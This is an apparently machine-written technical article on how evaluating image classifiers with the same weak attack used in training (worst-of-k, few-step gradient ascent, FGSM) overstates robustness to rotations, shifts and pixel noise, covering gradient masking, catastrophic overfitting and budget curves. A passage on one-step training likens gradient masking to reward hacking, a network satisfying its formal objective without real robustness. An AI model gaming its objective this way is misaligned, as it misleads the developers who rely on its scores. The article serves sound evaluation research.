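# Overstated robustness to parametric perturbations when training and evaluation use the same weak attack

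## Perturbations with a few parameters and what robust accuracy measures

Robustness to parametric perturbations is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes in a way that a few numbers describe. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. The change is usually one that occurs in ordinary photographs, such as a tilt, a sideways shift of a few pixels, or an increase in contrast. To measure this robustness, researchers search for settings of the numbers that make the classifier mislabel each test image, and they report the share of images for which the search found none. Many of them also run such a search during training, so that the network learns from difficult versions of each picture. When they use the same weak search for training and evaluation, the reported share can be well above the true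 one.

### The perturbation set

Transforming an image $x$ with parameters $\theta$ produces the image $T(x;\theta)$. The parameters come from a bounded set $\Theta$. The perturbation set of $x$ consists of every image $T(x;\theta)$ with $\theta$ in $\Theta$, and an attacker may choose any of them.

The standard example comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotate an image about its centre by an angle $\varphi$ and then shift it by $\delta u$ pixels horizontally and $\delta v$ vertically, so that $\theta = (\delta u, \delta v, \varphi)$ and the pixel at $(u,v)$ moves to

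$$u' = u\cos\varphi - v\sin\varphi + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi + \delta v.$$

The rotation is at most 30 degrees in either direction, and the shift is at most roughly a tenth of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 24 pixels on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Black pixels fill the areas left empty.

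The limits matter because the original label has to stay correct, and a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, suggest setting the range of angles by experiment, as the range over which people take about the same time to label the image.

The same notation also covers non-geometric changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses it for natural variation such as lighting, snow, rain and haze. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) combines rotations of up to 10 degrees with contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.4 to test a system that estimates position and orientation from images.

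Most research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model err, concerns a different perturbation set, in which the attacker may change every pixel value independently by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ such values, so the attacker controls 3,072 numbers instead of three. Neither set contains the other. A tilt of a few degrees can move a dark edge onto pixels that were light, changing them by far more than $\varepsilon$, though a person would hardly notice.

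### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a bad version of itself. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, and with parametric changes in place of their pixel noise, the aim is to find network weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\; L\big(f_w(T(x_i;\theta)),\,y_i\big).$$

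Here $f_w$ is the network, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$, and the loss $L$ grows as the network puts less probability on that label. Mądry and colleagues call the search for the worst $\theta$ the inner maximization and the adjustment of the weights the outer minimization. Their formulation guarantees that if the loss is small at the true maximum, no allowed perturbation fools the network on that image. But training uses the $\theta$ that the search finds, which may not be the true maximum. If the search misses a region of $\Theta$, the network is not trained on perturbations from that region.

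This is less of a worry for pixel noise. Mądry and colleagues started gradient ascent from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima with similar loss values, so almost any of them would give a similarly strong attack. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift, they saw many separate peaks, a lot of them low. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat regions. The angles that fooled a classifier on a given image were also scattered, with correctly classified angles in between.

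Part of the reason is that a pixel's value changes nonlinearly as the image rotates. The source of a rotated pixel usually lands between grid positions in the original image, so its value is usually computed by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) write out the weights in *Certified geometric robustness*. As the angle changes, the source moves from one group of four pixels to the next. For a pixel at the middle of the edge of a CIFAR-10 image, 16 pixels from the centre, the source sweeps an arc of about 17 pixels between −30 and 30 degrees, and the pixel's value rises and falls with the picture's content along that arc. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) gives this nonlinearity as the reason why proving robustness to geometric changes is intrinsically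 harder than proving it for pixel noise.

The network itself can also make the loss jump between neighbouring shifts, even when the picture looks the same to a person. Most convolutional networks reduce the resolution of their internal maps in several steps by keeping only every second position. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) draws on an older signal-processing result that, after such subsampling, a shift of the input produces a clean shift of the internal map only if its length is a multiple of the subsampling factor. A network that halves the resolution five times, as ResNet-50 does, has an overall factor of 32. Shifts in the ImageNet example are at most 24 pixels, so no nonzero shift meets this condition. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) reports that small shifts can drastically change a network's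 output, and proposes blurring the maps before each reduction.

### Three ways to search

A forward pass runs the network once on one image to get its output. A backward pass computes gradients, the directions in which the loss rises fastest, and takes roughly as much computation again. Almost every search over a few parameters is a version of one of three methods, which differ mainly in how they use these passes.

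**Worst-of-k** draws $k$ settings of $\theta$ at random from $\Theta$, runs the network on each, and keeps the one with the highest loss. With $k = 1$ it amounts to ordinary random data augmentation. A test takes $k$ forward passes per image and no backward passes, and the tester needs only the network's outputs. Training adds one backward pass, on the version with the highest loss, to update the weights. For $k = 10$ that is eleven passes per image, compared with two in ordinary training, and Engstrom and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of about six.

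**Gradient ascent on θ** starts from a random setting and repeatedly moves the angle and the shifts in the direction that raises the loss, pulling them back whenever they leave $\Theta$. This is possible because interpolation is differentiable, so the gradient passes through the network and the transformation to the three parameters. Each of the $T$ steps takes a forward and a backward pass, and a restart from a new random point repeats all $T$ steps. Engstrom and colleagues used 200 steps for testing, each 0.01 of the parameter range. Yang and colleagues used only 5 steps inside training. The method requires full access to the network. Because the gradient describes the loss only near the current point, ascent that starts on the slope of a low peak leads to the top of that peak, and on a flat stretch the gradient gives hardly any direction.

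**Grid search** divides $\Theta$ into evenly spaced settings and tries all of them. Engstrom and colleagues used 5 values for each shift direction and 31 for the angle, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ forward passes per image and no backward passes. This is feasible because there are only three parameters. A grid over 3,072 pixel values would need $2^{3072}$ points with just two values each. Even 775 passes are too many during training, because grid search multiplies the computation in every step by a factor that Engstrom and colleagues say can easily be 100 or 1,000.

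Any of these searches can stop at the first misclassified version of an image, because one failure is enough to show that the network is not robust on that image. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) points out that common software for gradient attacks runs every step without checking for a misclassification. With the check, only the images on which the search finds no misclassification use the full budget, so robust networks take more computation to test.

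The search in training is for the version of an image with the highest loss, while the search in testing is for any version that the network misclassifies, and these can be different images. Suppose that at one angle the network gives the correct class probability 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, and at another angle it gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55. The loss is higher at the first angle, but the network misclassifies the image only at the second. A worst-of-k test that checks only the draw with the highest loss would miss this error, so a test should count an image as failed if the network misclassifies any draw.

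### Robust accuracy and why attacks bound it from above

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly as they stand. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set:

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f_w(T(x_i;\theta)) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum makes the definition strict: a single bad angle anywhere in the range turns an image's contribution from 1 to 0.

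An attack tries only some finite collection $A_i \subset \Theta$ for image $i$. Measured robust accuracy is the same formula with $A_i$ in place of $\Theta$. A minimum over part of a set is never below the minimum over the whole, so measured robust accuracy is never below robust accuracy on the same images. This holds however the search chose its points, whether by ten random draws or a fine grid. A misclassified rotation proves that the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can check it with one forward pass. If the search finds none, it has shown only that the model is correct at the points it tried.

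The grid of 775 points uses 31 angles from −30 to 30 degrees, spaced 2 degrees apart. A network that misclassifies an image only between 16.5 and 17.5 degrees will classify it correctly at 16 and 18 degrees and be counted as robust on that image. Yang and colleagues also tested some of their networks on a finer grid of 7,500 points. Every accuracy they report for it is slightly lower, so the coarser grid missed some failures.

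A failed attack therefore does not justify the word "guarantee". *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* uses the term "guaranteed robustness zone" where attacks reached a limit of 45 degrees without breaking the system. Failed searches by themselves show only that those searches found nothing there. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that, for pixel noise, accuracy against a fixed set of attacks shows robustness only to those attacks.

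Testing on more images does not correct an overestimate of robustness caused by a weak attack. Clean accuracy on a sample is too high or too low by chance, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, observe that the loss measured against a particular attack is biased below the true worst-case loss, however large the sample. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A network can score well because few bad inputs exist or because the attack misses the ones that do, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

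A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certification, which proves that no setting in a range causes an error. The method of Cohen and colleagues cuts the range of angles into short intervals. For each interval, it computes linear bounds on every pixel that contain all the rotated images, then bounds the network's output for every image within those pixel bounds. Some of these images are not rotations of the original, so the proof can fail for an image that is in fact robust. On the first 100 MNIST test images, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the method certified 98% when the intervals were 1 degree wide but only 86% when they were 6 degrees wide. Clean accuracy on those images was also 98%. Clean accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy because the range includes zero rotation, so robust accuracy here is exactly 98%. For a CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 10 degrees, the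 method certified 65% and clean accuracy was 74%, so robust accuracy lies between those two values.

When the perturbation set is finite, testing every perturbation gives the robust accuracy without any proof. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests image classifiers on all 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, with pixels that leave one side re-entering at the other. The measured value is therefore the robust accuracy, but only for that set of shifts. The comparison includes networks that use the subsampling scheme from *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020), which makes predictions fully consistent under whole-pixel shifts. These networks kept their accuracy on the whole-pixel grid but lost a little on a grid of half-pixel shifts.

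### The attack for training and the attack for testing

A robust classifier's score depends on two searches. The training attack approximates the inner maximization and affects the weights, while the test attack searches with the weights fixed and determines the reported accuracy. The two attacks can differ, and a search that is feasible at test time may take too much computation during training. Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps with 64 original images in each, or about 5 million image presentations. Evaluating a 775-point grid at every presentation would have taken about 4 billion forward passes, whereas evaluating it on the 10,000 test images takes under 8 million. They therefore trained with worst-of-10 or 5 steps of gradient ascent and tested with the grid. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier also trained with worst-of-10 and tested with the grid.

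Gradient ascent can be useful for training even when it is a poor test of robustness. Yang and colleagues found that it gave only a "very loose upper bound" on robust accuracy, even for networks trained with it, yet training with it produced some of their best scores against the grid. A plausible explanation is that training returned to each CIFAR-10 image about a hundred times, from a new random start each time, so a later search could find a bad angle that an earlier one had missed. A test that runs the search only once per image is more likely to miss that angle.

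Matched evaluation tests a network with the same attack, at the same budget, that was used to train it. As with any attack, the measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, but here training has already fitted the weights to the attack that sets the bound.

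## Why reusing the training attack overstates robustness

A tester can go beyond matched evaluation by raising the training attack's budget or by switching to a different attack. Each change exposes errors that the other may miss.

Suppose someone trains a network with worst-of-10 on rotations and shifts, and the matched test also draws ten random settings per image. Drawing a thousand settings from the same range would catch errors that ten draws usually miss, because enough random draws will eventually hit any region of errors they can reach. A grid search is a different attack, which misses only error regions small enough to fit between its points.

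Running an attack more times can reveal more errors only if the extra runs reach new points. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack on pixel values that takes very little compute, calculates the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. It is deterministic, so a thousand runs on one image all return the same perturbed image. Only a different attack can reveal errors elsewhere in the perturbation set.

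Increasing the number of draws from ten to a thousand cannot raise measured accuracy if the thousand include the original ten, but switching to a different attack can if the new attack is weaker against that network, as gradient ascent on rotation angles was for Yang and colleagues. A tester who adds an attack should therefore keep the training attack and count an image as failed if either one finds an error.

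### How many errors random draws miss

An image's failure share $p$ is the probability that the network misclassifies the image under a random draw from the perturbation set. If the draws are uniform, $p$ is the fraction of the parameter range on which the network is wrong.

A single draw misses the error with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The image counts as robust only if all of them miss. Averaging over the test images gives the expected score of a worst-of-$k$ test:

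$$A_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big].$$

An image that the network gets right everywhere has $p=0$ and adds 1 to the average at any budget. An image with $p=1$ adds 0. For every image in between, the term shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, so $A_k$ falls towards the share of images with $p=0$, which is robust accuracy. (Strictly, a network could fail at one isolated angle that a random draw has no chance of hitting. This hardly matters in practice, because a network's output varies continuously with the angle, and a misclassified setting almost always has misclassified neighbours.) The inflation is whatever the images with $p$ above zero still contribute:

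$$A_k - \mathrm{RA} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k;\ p>0\big],$$

where images with $p=0$ count as zero in the average.

In the earlier example, the network misclassifies an image only between 16.5 and 17.5 degrees, in a range of 60 degrees. If it does so whatever the shift, then $p = 1/60$, and ten draws miss the error 85% of the time. If the error also requires each of the two shifts to fall within a particular one-pixel stretch of a six-pixel range, then $p = 1/2160$. Ten draws then miss the error 99.5% of the time, and a tester needs about 1,500 draws for an even chance of finding it. Finding an error with 95% probability takes about $3/p$ draws, so ten draws are reliable only for images that the network misclassifies on a quarter of the range or more.

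The score at one budget doesn't show how much it overstates robustness. A worst-of-10 score of 84.6% could come from a network that is fully robust on 84.6% of the images, or from one that fails on one setting in a million for each of those images and so has zero robust accuracy. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs $A_k$ at several budgets, which can all be computed from a single long run of draws per image.

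### Two models that change places

Inflation would do little harm if it raised every model's score by the same amount, because the ranking would survive. But it depends on how failure shares are spread over the images, and that can differ a great deal between models. Take two hypothetical models and 1,000 test images:

| Failure share $p$ | Chance of surviving 10 draws | Chance of surviving 100 draws | Images, model A | Images, model B |
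|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always wrong) | 0% | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | under 0.1% | 200 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 81.7% | 13.3% | 100 | 300 |
| 0.005 | 95.1% | 60.6% | 50 | 100 |
| 0 (robust) | 100% | 100% | 600 | 500 |

Multiplying each count by its chance of survival and adding up gives the expected scores:

| Draws per image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 84.6% |
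| 100 | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 50.1% |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 50% |

At ten draws model B leads by 9.5 points, although it is robust on 100 fewer images. Model A has 350 images that fail on some settings but not others, and ten draws find 199 of them because most fail on a fifth of the range. Model B has 450 such images, but ten draws find only 104 because most fail on one setting in fifty or fewer. The test therefore favours the model whose failures cover less of the range. Model A leads from 58 draws onward.

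In a single run of the ten-draw test, random variation in the draws moves either score by about 0.6 or 0.7 points (one standard deviation), far less than the gap. Repeating the test with fresh draws and averaging the results would therefore still give the wrong ranking.

Model B does better on a single random draw, erring 6.7% of the time against 9.2% for model A. Some researchers care about this average. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, call $p$ the "probabilistic vulnerability" of an input, following a definition by Webb and colleagues, and train networks to lower it. Their method gives less weight to the most extreme perturbations it finds, since a rare bad case hardly affects the average. The average may be the right measure for a camera that tilts at random, but it is a mistake to report a score that mostly reflects the average as worst-case accuracy.

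### What training removes and what it leaves

The argument so far applies however the two models were trained. Any model can have small failing regions, and a worst-of-10 test will miss many of them. Reusing the training attack overstates robustness further if training with that attack tends to produce models like B.

If a fraction $p$ of an image's perturbed versions are misclassified, ten random draws include at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$, both in worst-of-10 training and in a worst-of-10 test. This probability is 89% for $p=0.2$, 18% for $p=0.02$ and 5% for $p=0.005$. When the training draws include no error, the network updates on a version it already classifies correctly, which does little to fix errors elsewhere. If training processes each image about a hundred times, as Yang and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, the draws include an error about 89 times for $p=0.2$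 but only about 5 times for $p=0.005$. Training therefore mostly corrects the errors that the matched test would find, and the errors that remain tend to be those the test misses.

The argument could still fail, because five encounters may be enough to fix a small region, and a network that learns to handle 15 and 19 degrees may also handle 17 degrees. Settling this requires measuring failure shares in networks with and without such training.

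*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this kind for pixel noise. It covers 229 networks trained with 13 methods and estimates, for each correctly classified test image, how often the prediction stays correct when every pixel value changes by a random amount. One method adds a single random draw of uniform noise to each training image, which is worst-of-$k$ with $k=1$. The table gives the results for one CIFAR-10 architecture with noise of up to 0.03 on pixel values between 0 and 1. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The last row is for networks trained on a multi-step gradient attack.

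| Training | Clean accuracy | Average survival of one random draw | Images failing on more than 10% of draws | Images failing on more than 1% of draws | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| One random draw per image | 94.2% | 99.1% | 2.2% | 5.1% | about 0% |
| Multi-step gradient attack | 83.8% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

Training on random noise halved the share of images with a sizeable failing region but left accuracy under AutoAttack at about zero, so practically every image still had some perturbation that fooled the network. This matches the prediction that such training shrinks large failing regions while small ones survive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that networks trained this way had near-zero accuracy under strong attacks across all the datasets and architectures they tested.

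We can also estimate from these figures what a worst-of-10 test would have reported. Because $(1-p)^{10}$ is convex in $p$, its average over images is at least the tenth power of the average survival rate. For the network trained on random noise, whose average survival rate before rounding was 99.12%, this gives at least $0.9912^{10} \approx 91.5\%$ of the correctly classified images, or 86% of all test images. The network trained on the gradient attack cannot score above its clean accuracy of 83.8%. A worst-of-10 test would therefore rank the noise-trained network first, while AutoAttack puts it about 46 points behind. This is the same reversal as in the two-model example, but with real networks and a much larger gap.

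The size of that gap is specific to pixel noise. Noise on a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and harmful combinations of them can be extremely rare. For rotations and shifts, which have only a few parameters, a fine grid can measure the gap directly.

### When training breaks the attack

The other way training can inflate a matched score is through gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop helping an attack find the perturbations that the network still misclassifies. The best-documented cases come from work on pixel noise between 2016 and 2020, when several groups tried to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by using single-step gradient attacks.

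Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class that the network considers least likely. With changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under that same attack, close to its clean accuracy of 77.6%, while a network with ordinary training classified 29.5% correctly. When they ran the attack as a series of small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5% for the adversarially trained network and 0.7% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training therefore improved accuracy by 44 points under the attack used in training, but by less than one point under the multi-step version.

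When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, accuracy under attack was 88.7% for pixel changes of up to 8 levels, higher than the clean accuracy of 76.6%. True worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged image is itself in the perturbation set. They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to read the label from it. They reported that the effect disappears when the attack does not use the correct label, and also when it takes many steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the first of these findings, having observed label leaking without the correct label too. Its explanation is that after one-step training, a small step along the attack's direction can lower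 the loss, so the attack helps the network.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why one-step training can go wrong in this way. A one-step attack assumes that the loss is roughly linear around the image. A network can reach a low training loss by resisting all allowed perturbations, or by curving the loss sharply near each image so that the slope there leads the attack to a harmless perturbation. The training loss alone can't distinguish the two. The paper compares the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

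They tested this on the network from the 2016 experiments. Its gradients were larger than those of an ordinary network (average size 0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not become flat. But the one-step and multi-step attacks perturbed the input in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the ordinary network. They then changed the one-step attack to move every pixel value by half the allowed amount in a random direction before computing the gradient and using the other half. This still takes one gradient computation, but accuracy dropped from 73.4% to 35.2%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move left accuracy at 41.7%, so for this network adding a random first step lowered accuracy more than adding a second gradient step.

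Perturbations computed on an ordinary network of another design also caused more errors on the adversarially trained network (36.3%) than those computed on the trained network itself (26.6%). An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without, so the direct attack was failing for reasons other than robustness. Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot alter. This reduced the gradient masking and made the network more resistant to perturbations from unfamiliar networks, but not robust to multi-step attacks computed on its own weights.

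### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also work for a while and then fail suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a fairly robust network drops to 0% accuracy against projected gradient descent (PGD), while still resisting the training attack. PGD is the standard multi-step attack, which takes small gradient steps and clips the result back into the allowed set after each one. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the paper's network trained on plain FGSM ended with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

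The suspected cause of the collapse was a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Plain FGSM nearly always moves a pixel value by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so the network becomes robust at those extremes and stays vulnerable in between. Under PGD, the harmful perturbations for collapsed networks did tend to lie further inside the allowed range than those for healthy networks. Starting FGSM from a random point in the range raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44.0%, and a slightly larger step raised it to 46.1%. A step of $2\varepsilon$, which pushes almost every pixel value back to the extremes, returned it to 0%.

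*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation for why a random start helps. The random start shortens the perturbation on average, and the assumption that the loss changes linearly holds better over short distances. But at 16/255, training with the random start gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for training with ten-step PGD.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that some training perturbations lower the loss they are supposed to raise. A few of these appear before robustness collapses, and their number changes sharply when the collapse starts. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under FGSM rising quickly while accuracy under PGD goes to zero. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a CIFAR-10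 network every 100 batches as it collapsed. Over one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along that path the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so a developer who watched only that loss would have had almost no sign of the collapse.

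A gradient attack can expose the collapse if its budget is large enough. Pan also tested the network with PGD limited to three steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value at most 6/255 from its starting point. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86% after the collapse, while a ten-step attack defeated the network. Wong and colleagues had recommended a quick check during training, five PGD steps on a single batch, which detected the collapse early enough for them to stop in time. The two results are compatible, but they leave little margin between a check that detects the collapse and one that makes a collapsed network look robust.

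A training attack that takes little compute can still produce a good network. Wong and colleagues concluded from their successful runs that a rough search can be enough for training, but testing needs a strong one. They checked this on small MNIST networks with a method that computes robust accuracy exactly. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the network trained on one-step attacks was robust on 96.8% of images and the one trained on PGD on 96.7%. Testing with PGD had given 97.5% and 97.7%, so even a strong attack overstated robustness by up to one percentage point. Their 46.1% on CIFAR-10 is credible because they measured it with an attack far stronger than the one used in training. Accuracy against the training attack would not have shown whether that network had collapsed.

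### Optimising a stand-in for robustness

Uesato and colleagues attribute these failures to researchers optimising the loss against a particular attack instead of the true worst-case loss, both when they train a network and when they choose between designs. A model can lower its loss against the attack without lowering its worst-case loss, which makes it more obscure to that attack. They argue that the useful question is whether the test would detect bad inputs if the model had any. A tester can often answer this by reasoning about the attack and the model before running anything.

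*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* reports tests of several published defences against stronger attacks than the original evaluations used. One of these attacks, SPSA, needs no gradients from the network. It changes all pixel values at once by a small amount in random directions, compares the network's outputs on either side of the current image, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the slope. Because the changes have a definite size, the estimate can pick up a trend that the exact gradient at a single point misses. PixelDefend cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% in the original evaluation to 10%. Another defence, which removes perturbations with a trained denoiser, fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet once the attack took gradients through the denoiser as well as the classifier.

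Adversarial training with multi-step PGD scored 47% against a gradient attack and 51% against SPSA, a quite different attack. Although both training and testing relied on PGD, SPSA found an error that PGD had missed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive" because SPSA can miss errors too. Still, reusing an attack inflates the score in proportion to what that attack misses, and multi-step PGD on pixel noise seems to miss little. A search of ten draws or five gradient steps has not been shown to miss as little on rotations, where the loss has many low peaks and flat stretches.

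### The objection that random draws have no gradient to mask

A defender of worst-of-$k$ can reply that these failures all involve gradients. Worst-of-$k$ does not compute input gradients, so a network cannot weaken the attack by distorting the loss surface.

Training can change where an FGSM attack lands, because the perturbation depends on the network's weights, but it can't change where random draws land. The weights affect only which of the $k$ draws counts as the worst, so a network must be correct on most of the range to do well. A worst-of-10 score therefore provides a guarantee that an FGSM score doesn't. If $p$ is the probability of an error on a single random draw for a given input, $(1-p)^{10}$ is never larger than $1-p$, so a network that scores 84.6% on ten draws will also be right at least 84.6% of the time on one, up to sampling error. Extra draws also keep adding information,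 whereas repeating plain FGSM adds none.

But the formula for inflation contains no gradient, and a misclassified setting can escape random draws simply by being rare. How rare it can be depends on the number of parameters. Suppose a network fails when every parameter lies in the upper half of its range. With three parameters, the failure share is one in eight, and ten draws find it 74% of the time. With 3,072 pixel values, the share is $2^{-3072}$, and no feasible number of draws will find it. This is a reason to expect much less inflation for rotations than *PRBench* showed for noise-trained networks, but some is still possible, since the one-degree, one-pixel failure has a share of only 1/2160.

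Gradient masking can also mislead someone who trains with random draws and then checks the result with a gradient attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues included a method that draws random noise and trains on the draws with the highest losses, much like worst-of-$k$. The resulting network had 41.8% accuracy against 10-step PGD and 33.5% against 20-step PGD. Its accuracy fell to 0% against a 20-step attack that maximises the margin between the best wrong class and the correct one instead of the usual loss. They do not diagnose the cause, though uninformative gradients from the usual loss would produce this pattern. Someone who tested this network with its own random draws and then used 10-step PGD as an independent check would have reported about 42% robust accuracy, when the true figure was zero.

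## Restart and query-budget curves

A tester who suspects that an attack is missing errors can raise its budget and see how far measured robust accuracy falls. A budget curve plots this accuracy against the number of draws, restarts or network passes used on each image. For random draws, one long run is enough to plot the whole curve.

### Recording every draw

The tester fixes a maximum number of draws $K$, say 1,000, runs the network on $K$ random perturbations of each test image, and records whether the network was wrong on each draw. With 10,000 images this takes 10 million forward passes, about 30% more than the 775-point grid. The 10 million yes-or-no results fit into little more than a megabyte.

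The run should continue after the first error. Stopping there saves computation and gives the same score at $K$ draws, but it records only the position of the first error, which depends on the order of the draws. Continuing gives the total number of errors, $N$, which is the same in any order and distinguishes an image that fails on one draw in a thousand from one that fails on half of them.

The horizontal axis should be logarithmic. An image with failure share $p$ has a 90% chance of surviving about $0.1/p$ draws and a 5% chance of surviving $3/p$, so it usually drops out of the score within the same thirtyfold range of budgets, whatever $p$ is. A logarithmic axis shows all these drops at the same width. A linear axis that runs to 1,000 squeezes the first ten draws into 1% of its width and makes a slow decline at large budgets look flat.

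### Counting any error

An image counts as broken if the network misclassifies any of its draws. Some code checks only the draw with the highest loss, which can miss errors when there are more than two classes. In the earlier example with two angles, the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln$ of the probability of the correct class, is 0.92 at the angle the network gets right and 0.80 at the angle it gets wrong.

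The loss determines whether a prediction is correct only when it is low enough or high enough. If the correct class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one. If it has a probability below $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 therefore guarantees a correct answer and a loss above 2.30 guarantees an error, but anything in between can be either. With two classes the thresholds coincide, so there is no ambiguous range.

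*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020), which trains networks on rotated, shifted and otherwise distorted images, deals with this by ranking every setting that causes an error above every setting that does not, regardless of loss. Another remedy is to use the margin loss, which is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the correct one. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so if any sampled setting causes an error, the one with the highest margin loss does.

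Counting an image as broken if any draw produces an error assumes that the network always gives the same answer to the same image, but some defences add random noise inside the network. If such a network errs at random on 1% of its passes, a hundred draws will "break" about 63% of images even if every draw is the unchanged image. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out this inadvertent loss of accuracy and avoids it by fixing a set of noise vectors before running a series of attacks on an image.

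### Scores at smaller budgets

From $N$ errors in $K$ draws, the tester can work out how an attack with fewer draws would have done. If $k$ of the $K$ draws are chosen at random, the chance that none of them is an error is

$$\hat s_k = \binom{K-N}{k}\Big/\binom{K}{k}.$$

The average of $\hat s_k$ over the test images estimates $A_k$, the expected score of a worst-of-$k$ test. At $k=K$, each term is 1 if $N=0$ and 0 otherwise, so the average is the plain score of the full run.

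The estimate is unbiased. The network is right on all of any particular $k$ draws with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the formula averages over every possible choice of $k$ draws, so its expected value is also $(1-p)^k$. The estimate is also much less noisy than a single short test, because the estimate for ten draws uses all 1,000. In the earlier two-model example, the random variation of 0.6 or 0.7 points in a ten-draw score would shrink by roughly a factor of ten.

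Estimating $p$ by $N/K$ and computing $(1-N/K)^k$ overstates survival, because $(1-p)^k$ is convex in $p$. For example, if an image has one error in 1,000 draws, the full run broke it, so its contribution at $k=1{,}000$ should be 0. This estimate gives $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. At 500 draws it gives 61%, compared with 50% from the unbiased formula.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses the same unbiased formula to estimate pass@k, the share of programming problems that a language model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. An attempt that passes corresponds to a draw that breaks an image, so pass@k corresponds to $1-A_k$. The paper found that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k, which is the same bias with the opposite sign.

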